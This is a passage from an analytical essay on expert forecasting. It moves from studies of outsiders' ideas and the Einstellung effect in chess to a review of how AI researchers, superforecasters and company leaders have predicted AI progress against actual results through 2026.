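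The experiment only supports asking outsiders whose fields have a version of the same problem, since all the participants came from such fields. It suggests a simple change to surveys like TRW's, in which each panellist listed events that would affect his own group's products. TRW could also have asked its car engineers about electronics and its electronics engineers about cars.

Franke and colleagues also tried to estimate how much asking outsiders adds to sales. They compared the 0.19 gain in novelty from asking outsiders with the 0.30 gain from asking the strongest lead user instead of an average person in the field. They divided 3M's $128 million advantage in forecast sales in the same proportion and credited outsiders with over $40 million per project. They warned readers not to take the figure literally, which is sensible because the calculation applies ratings of five-minute telephone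 answers to sales that 3M had only forecast.

The short time limit may also have hurt the insiders. People usually start with what they know, so a carpenter given an afternoon might have got past the obvious improvements to a mask. But outsiders might also have used the extra time to make their ideas more practical.

Even the blind ratings measured only how good an idea looked, since nobody waited to see whether manufacturers would sell the equipment. If usefulness affects what gets made, a forecaster who added outsiders' ideas to a list would probably miss fewer innovations but raise more false alarms.

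### Chess masters and the familiar solution

Franke and colleagues could not tell why the outsiders' ideas were more novel. The outsiders may have brought solutions from their own fields, or they may have been less attached to existing solutions. Psychologists have studied such attachment as the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one.

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested strong chess players with a position that White could win in five moves by smothered mate, a sequence every young player learns. White could also win in three moves by a less familiar route. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time.

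All six Grand Masters, the highest rank, found the three-move win. So did three of the six International Masters and two of the 11 Masters, but none of the 11 Candidate Masters. The researchers then showed the players who had missed it almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. All of them now found the three-move win, so they had been capable of finding it the first time.

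The effect was very large. Weaker players tried only the second position, where the familiar win was unavailable. Class B players solved it 13% of the time, close to the Masters' 18% on the first position, although Masters are about three standard deviations stronger. In ordinary play, a player that much weaker would have practically no chance.

All the players saw smothered mate first and then looked for something better, but those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. The successful players took about as long to find the shorter win, so longer searching does not explain their success. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, a later summary of research on players' eye movements, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that the first idea keeps directing attention towards evidence that fits it, even when players believe they are looking for alternatives.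 An expert's assurance that he has considered other possibilities is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

Other experts greatly overestimated how many players would find the shorter solution. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 strong players, who predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. One of the 12 insisted that "no Master would miss" it. In fact, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters found it.

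The strongest experts were again the least affected in both of two further experiments, although the groups were small. In four positions that offered both a good, familiar move and a better one, International and Grand Masters found the better move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. In the third experiment, specialists in one line of play had to return to a plan they had just correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five Grand Masters did so, but none of the seven other players did.

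This counts against replacing experts with people who know less. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the first position to several players below Candidate Master level, and all of them missed the shorter win. The researchers attribute the Grand Masters' flexibility to their greater knowledge, which would make the less familiar solution easier to recall.

A change in the rules might be a closer parallel to a new technology. In an earlier experiment that Bilalić and colleagues discuss, experts and novices played a modified version of bridge against a computer. Deep changes to the rules disrupted the experts' play more than the novices', but the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge experts are not experts in a different game. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of expertise, but industry insiders may be in much the same position when the basis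 of competition changes.

When researchers moved one bishop, every chess expert who had been stuck found the three-move checkmate. Linstone's team at Lockheed tried something similar by imposing artificial constraints to discourage the usual answers. But a chess player can confirm a three-move checkmate within seconds, whereas an engineer who thought of an unusual product in 1967 might have had to wait decades to learn whether anyone would buy it.

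## How AI experts' forecasts have compared with events

Since 2016, AI researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have made hundreds of predictions with specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the predictions scored so far cover only a few years. Large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) improved very quickly in those years, so the results show how well people forecast when progress is fast.

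### The first wave of optimism

AI researchers got their reputation for overpromising in the field's first two decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion until 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he was forecasting something similar for about 1994. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their original sources, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973.

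He also found that people often exaggerate it. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

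In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years. About three in five were therefore too optimistic.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has run the best-known modern surveys. In 2016 she wrote to researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 of them (21%) replied. She asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

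In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the researchers' median dates with events. He counted six milestones that had arrived earlier than expected and six that were late. AI began writing passable high-school essays in 2023, the year forecast. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been confident that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. The grading took some judgment, and Alexander's tables are inconsistent about whether AI has learned to transcribe accented speech as well as a person.

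Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, most of them new. Alexander found that nine milestones had come early and none had come late. This result counts less against the experts than it seems to, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when he graded it in 2023.

The researchers' stated ranges are better evidence that they forecast poorly. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the researchers had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

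AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something already achieved. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and the judges concluded that it met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

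Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a specific date. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. Someone who always answers "about six years" will look accurate if the event happens in six years and badly wrong if it happens in one, so the good results of 2016 may be partly luck. The researchers did move some dates in the right direction. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. AI had done so by 2026, so the first forecast was 40 years too late and the second was 11 years too late.

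The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. In 2016 Grace asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138. Rephrasing the question moved the date by 77 years, so few respondents can have had a considered view of it.

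In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. ChatGPT and its successors had brought the median date for machines doing every task forward by 13 years since the 2022 survey, to 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2116, down from 2164 but still 69 years later than the date for every task.

### Forecasting contests

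Surveys give respondents little reason to try hard, so some researchers have offered prizes. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

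- On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022. The best score was 50.3%.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%.
- AI recognised actions in videos somewhat better than they predicted.
- AI did somewhat worse than they predicted at recognising images altered to fool it.

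The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise by about six points, and it rose by 43. However, the result that set the new record appeared on the day the contest closed. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too optimistic. It could have been too optimistic by only about six points, though, because a record never falls.

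The forecasters still deserve some blame, because they also gave probabilities, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of their probability distributions. Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had put only about a 25% chance on a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, made overconfidence the theme of a 2025 retrospective on AI forecasts.

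Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and the number of research papers, and probably slightly too high for economic indicators. Across all 69 questions there was no clear bias. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures track AI progress at all, including the total computing power of the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

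### AI experts against generalists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that allows a direct comparison of insiders with outsiders. It brought together 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened on four tests of AI:

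| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025. A common way to score probability forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

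The experts were less wrong on all four tests, giving each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The factor of two to four is a fairer measure of the experts' advantage, because multiplying treats the results as independent and all four depended on language models getting better. The MATH and MMLU results also overlap with Steinhardt's, so the two contests partly reflect the same surprise.

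Enthusiasm may be as good an explanation as knowledge for the experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI. In the same tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. They expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

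As individuals, neither group's forecasters did better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Many questions were about slowly changing quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules.

### Forecasts for a single year

By the end of 2024, forecasters had become much better at predicting AI benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 survey respondents, most of whom had a few years' experience in AI. They were unusually bullish about AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

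| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a desktop computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
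| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The worst errors were about revenue and public opinion rather than technical progress. Even this group of enthusiasts underestimated how much people would pay for AI. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains part of the error, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

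The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded its own year-ahead predictions since 2018. Its tally in *Predictions* is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Full hits make up 48%, close to the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener. The similarity means little, because a forecaster can raise or lower such a figure by choosing safer or bolder predictions.

### The Institute's expert panel

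In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public, to track how their views changed (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, up from 19% at the time of the forecast. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more.

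The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions of which people had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Doubters thought the problems needed deep new concepts that language models could not supply. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

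The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. A quarter of the experts had put the chance of such a result by 2030 at 10% or less. A single event cannot refute a 10% forecast, and some panellists had given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers as the experts. In November 2025, the Metaculus crowd's median date for the next solution of a Millennium problem, by anyone, was September 2031, as shown beside isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*.

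The leaders of AI companies expected far more progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who predicted in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The panellists gave, on average, a 23% chance that most of them would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid".

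Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of American code within six months, which one panellist called "a fantastic dud", did not come true for the country as a whole by its stated date. But Infobae, citing an Anthropic securities filing, reported in October 2026 that the company's model, Claude, had written over 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions in September. As with TRW's forecast of electric cars, a forecaster can be badly wrong about when and how widely something will happen without being wrong about the technology.

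By spring 2026, the panel had raised its expectations for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 53% of the experts who answered both times thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040, up from 38% nine months earlier. Superforecasters raised their expectations more than experts did.

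Even so, the experts had trouble keeping up with AI progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. On April 20, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. By then AI had made 84% of the expected gain, with more than seven months left. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a similar forecast made in mid-January already looked clearly too cautious by early March.

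### Test scores, real work and moving dates

Benchmark makers now struggle to write tests that stay difficult for AI models. Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues created Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the exam. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, gives 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone probably don't explain such a large rise.

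Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. Panellists who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem had pointed out that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A year earlier, the median expert had expected AI to score 75% on the easier tiers by 2030.

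Ordinary work has proved harder. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. Epoch is a small organisation marking work by its own criteria, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Even so, Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 looks far too bold, and someone who had forecast the benchmark scores perfectly could still have been wrong about which jobs AI would do well.

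Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything have mostly moved earlier, though not steadily. According to Alexander, the Metaculus date for an easier version of "general AI" dropped from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, drifted most of the way back, and fell again in April 2022. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a detailed model in 2020 that gave a median of about 2052. Two years later, she moved her own estimate to 2040.

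The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario "AI 2027", revised its forecast much more sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all its authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

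Six months earlier, the panel's experts had given a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superforecasters had given 2047. The Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. That year is halfway between their median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, so it corresponds to a probability of about 62.5%, which falls to 50% when multiplied by 0.8.

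Some of the gap between 2027 and 2057 comes from differing definitions, since an AI could replace AI researchers long before it could replace lawyers. Definitions made a similar difference in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. "Advanced AI" had to pass a long conversation test, some exams and a test on an old Atari game, while AGI had to be a cheap and full substitute for human labour.

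The revisions toward earlier dates suggest that current forecasts may still be too late. Someone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year has reason to move it now. But after GPT-3, Metaculus forecasters moved theirs too much earlier, then reversed most of the change.

### Low, high, and who did better

Forecasters have most reliably underestimated AI's scores on mathematics and language benchmarks, at least until the survey for 2025. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the field's early decades, forecasters expected general intelligence too soon, and some of the boldest recent promises by company leaders have also been too optimistic. Forecasters have overestimated AI's ability to withstand trick images, as well as the level of public concern. Their forecasts about games and physical skills were mixed at best. In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well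 as the best humans by about 2021, but it still could not when Alexander checked in 2023.

AI experts have had a small advantage over generalists in forecasting AI. In his 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranked the AI experts in the Institute's tournament above the superforecasters, and the superforecasters above the Hypermind entrants. Several superforecasters had at first missed a published result that raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt had previously thought experts were worse than forecasters, based on remarks in hallways. The experts did better when they were asked for formal predictions and offered a small reward for accuracy.

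He ranked the Metaculus crowd, which anyone may join, equal to himself and above the experts. On the Institute's panel, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so working on AI seems to have made little difference to people's expectations of it. The general public expected less progress than the experts on most questions, and in the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public who took part were far less accurate than either group.

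A good short-term record does not yet show whose long-term forecast to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on its 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

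## Whether AI experts resemble industry insiders

AI researchers have underestimated some kinds of progress and overestimated others, but their mistakes may differ from those attributed to industry insiders. In theories of insider error, people go wrong by extrapolating from a product they already sell and listening to their existing customers. Many of the people usually called AI experts sell nothing, and the others sell very different things.

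### Who the insiders would be

The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most resemble the computer makers of the 1960s. They sell large language models as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks, and they advertise benchmark scores much as disk-drive makers advertised capacity. If they forecast like Perkin-Elmer's engineers, they will predict gains in benchmark scores quite well but misjudge a system that works on a different principle.

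These laboratories are entrants in other markets. OpenAI, for example, had no law practice or software consultancy to protect when it released ChatGPT. Its staff therefore have little reason to overlook AI's effects on lawyers and programmers, and some reason to exaggerate them.

Academic AI researchers have no product to extrapolate from, only a line of research. According to AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, they learned to avoid speculating about the future after over-promising led to several AI "winters". That habit would make them predict too little progress. The report also says that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading system's behaviour with statements in plain English. And because the leading models cost too much for universities to build,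 academics may know less than laboratory staff about upcoming advances.

Law firms, hospitals and software companies fit Christensen's theory best, since they have existing customers and settled ways of making money. A law firm partner might describe AI as faster document review for the firm's current clients, much as RCA used transistors in the markets it already served. The partner could easily overlook people who have never been able to afford a lawyer. But most participants in surveys and forecasting contests on AI progress have been AI researchers and skilled forecasters, so we have less evidence about how people in these organizations forecast AI.

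### Fermi, Wright and the case for expecting surprises

Some writers infer from the history of technology that experts underrate AI because they can't foresee breakthroughs. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the scientists building them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

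The philosopher Toby Ord used both stories in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He concluded from them that we should become more sceptical of a technology when eminent scientists confidently dismiss it, but that their record is not good enough for us to bet our lives on their being right.

In a reply posted on LessWrong, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird (2020) accepted much of this but thought the stories were weaker evidence than they appeared. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so nobody can tell from this case whether Fermi was a bad forecaster. His colleague Isidor Rabi made the better objection at the time, that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

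Wilbur Wright told his story in a 1908 speech, seven years after the supposed forecast. He may have embellished it, or he may have been venting frustration in 1901 rather than estimating a date. Ord's third example is Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard is supposed to have thought of the chain reaction the next morning, but Ord explains in a footnote that Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard and prompted him to look for a way to release atomic energy.

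Aird's more important objection is about how people chose the examples. Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted to make similar points and drew on the same few cases. Someone looking for four striking mistakes would probably find them whether experts were right 1% or 99% of the time.

A reader of Aird's post replied that it makes little practical difference whether an expert is wrong or describes a 10% chance in words that make it sound negligible. I agree, since a government that heard "remote possibility" in 1939 might have done nothing. But this is a reason to ask experts for numbers, which the surveys of AI researchers already do.

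Wright and Fermi are also odd examples of insider blindness. Neither had an existing product to defend, and both were working on the thing they thought unlikely or distant, so they misjudged their own chances of success. IBM's neglect of minicomputers was a different kind of mistake, because IBM could already have built them. The scored forecasts of AI benchmarks are much better evidence that AI researchers can underrate AI, and nobody chose those lists of forecasts for their errors.

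Yudkowsky also thought that outsiders might see little sign of AGI before it arrived, just as most people learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima. Aird answered that the bomb was a secret military project, while AI research was, if anything, worryingly open. That answer was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because the leading laboratories have become much more guarded about their progress.

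If experts forecast badly, AI could arrive later than they expect as well as sooner. A reader who partly distrusts an expert should move the expert's forecast toward the estimate the reader would have made without it. Suppose that estimate is a 30% chance of some development by 2035, and the reader gives it 20% weight and the expert's forecast 80%. If the expert says 2%, the reader should raise that to about 8%. If the expert says 90%, the reader should lower it to 78%.

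### Whether language models will reach a limit

Critics of the AI laboratories draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They think the companies are extrapolating from language models and will miss either the technology's limits or a better approach developed elsewhere.

In a survey that accompanied the AAAI report, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI, according to TechSpot. About 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to The Decoder, the report's panel of 24 experienced researchers found that the systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and lacked the kind of memory people have for past events.

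The 76% may represent fewer people than it seems to. Respondents chose which of the report's subjects to answer questions about, and only 31% of them, about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body. If equally few answered the question about AGI, the sceptical majority would be about 110 people, possibly those with the strongest opinions.

Three well-known researchers have made the case in more detail:

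- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks a system has to learn how the physical world behaves, which it cannot do from text alone.
- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), wrote a 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, which people often quote in support of scaling. It argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models mostly imitate what people have written, and do not learn from the results of their own actions.
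- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel later that year that the period of easy gains from scaling was giving way to one that needed new research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do.

None of the three expects AI to stall permanently. Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He runs a company that aims to build one, and LeCun has since left Meta to start a company based on his own approach. Like the laboratories, both have a stake in the outcome, so their doubts about language models are not those of neutral outsiders.

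Answers to the survey's main question would be hard to score as right or wrong because the question included no date and the meaning of "current approaches" was already shifting. By early 2025, companies were selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A judge would have to decide whether these models were a new approach or an extension of existing ones.

Anyone who took the survey as a sign that progress was about to stall has been wrong so far, since scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen steeply. The respondents may still be right about AGI. When Epoch AI tried recent models on its own research tasks, it found weaknesses that sound rather like the ones the critics described.

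Albright's scores for the 1967 list suggest that people who extend trends in computing have a good record. The trends in transatlantic travel looked just as good in 1969 and then stopped. A sceptic about language models needs a reason to think the current trend will end soon, beyond the fact that trends do end. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever each offer one, so their views are more useful than a general warning about extrapolation.

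A sceptic can also be right that one approach will fail but wrong that the technology won't arrive. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists fix on a single scenario and forget that a technology needs only one route to work. If there were five independent routes to AGI, each with a 20% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Showing that one route was hopeless would only lower this to about 59%. The real routes are not independent, since most need the same chips and many of the same researchers, so the true chances would be lower.

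The laboratories would also probably not miss a better approach. A new learning method that raised scores for the same customers would be a sustaining technology in Christensen's sense, even if the science was completely new, and established firms in the disk-drive industry led such changes. Henderson and Clark's theory gives more cause for concern, because the laboratories have organised their teams around one way of building a model and might misjudge a rearrangement of familiar parts. But their staff move between companies and start new ones, which makes it harder for the whole field to share one blind spot.

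### What the laboratories gain and what they keep private

AI laboratories benefit from high expectations. Fortune points out that forecasts of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. The forecasters may still believe what they say. In the wheat-price experiment that Silberzahn describes, a stake in the outcome swayed people's forecasts even though they could earn a reward for accuracy.

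Some critics go further and accuse companies of dwelling on extreme dangers to make their products seem important and to distract from present harms. The AAAI report mentions this suspicion but questions whether a company benefits from saying its technology may end humanity.

The best test of what a laboratory knows and discloses is a study of Anthropic by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was then preparing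 a public share sale that could have been the largest ever.

The doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress is a judgement, and the estimates vary widely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI's own help with about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice.

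Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the matter. Outsiders forecasting AI progress have to trust METR's judgement or ignore what may be the most relevant data.

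Anthropic seems to have understated its progress in public, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate it. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

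The gap between "not yet two" and "about two" is small, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A company with a safety threshold has some reason to report progress just below it, even if it also wants to impress investors. A reader who discounts every laboratory's claims would therefore sometimes lower an estimate that was already too low.

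Insiders may well have the best information about AI, but their impressions of their own productivity are a poor way to obtain it. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

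### Capability and its effects on society

METR measured how fast models improve on tasks that a computer can grade. An expert could forecast that improvement correctly and still be wrong about AI's effect on the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They criticise AI executives for ignoring the obstacles to this change, and defenders of existing professions for treating those obstacles as permanent.

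Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight years to test it. If AI cut discovery to one month, the total would fall from 12 years to a little over eight. Someone who forecast the breakthrough in discovery perfectly, and concluded that new medicines would arrive dozens of times faster, would be badly wrong. Unlike many sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could shorten the trials.

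Two of the three had already set out much of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". The AI Futures Project replied that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and become so capable that such calculations about obstacles will be irrelevant.

METR's findings support the first step of that reply, since AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. They provide much less evidence about whether hospitals or courts would then change quickly. The acceleration also may not extend to all of AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended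 AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. METR likewise understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon.

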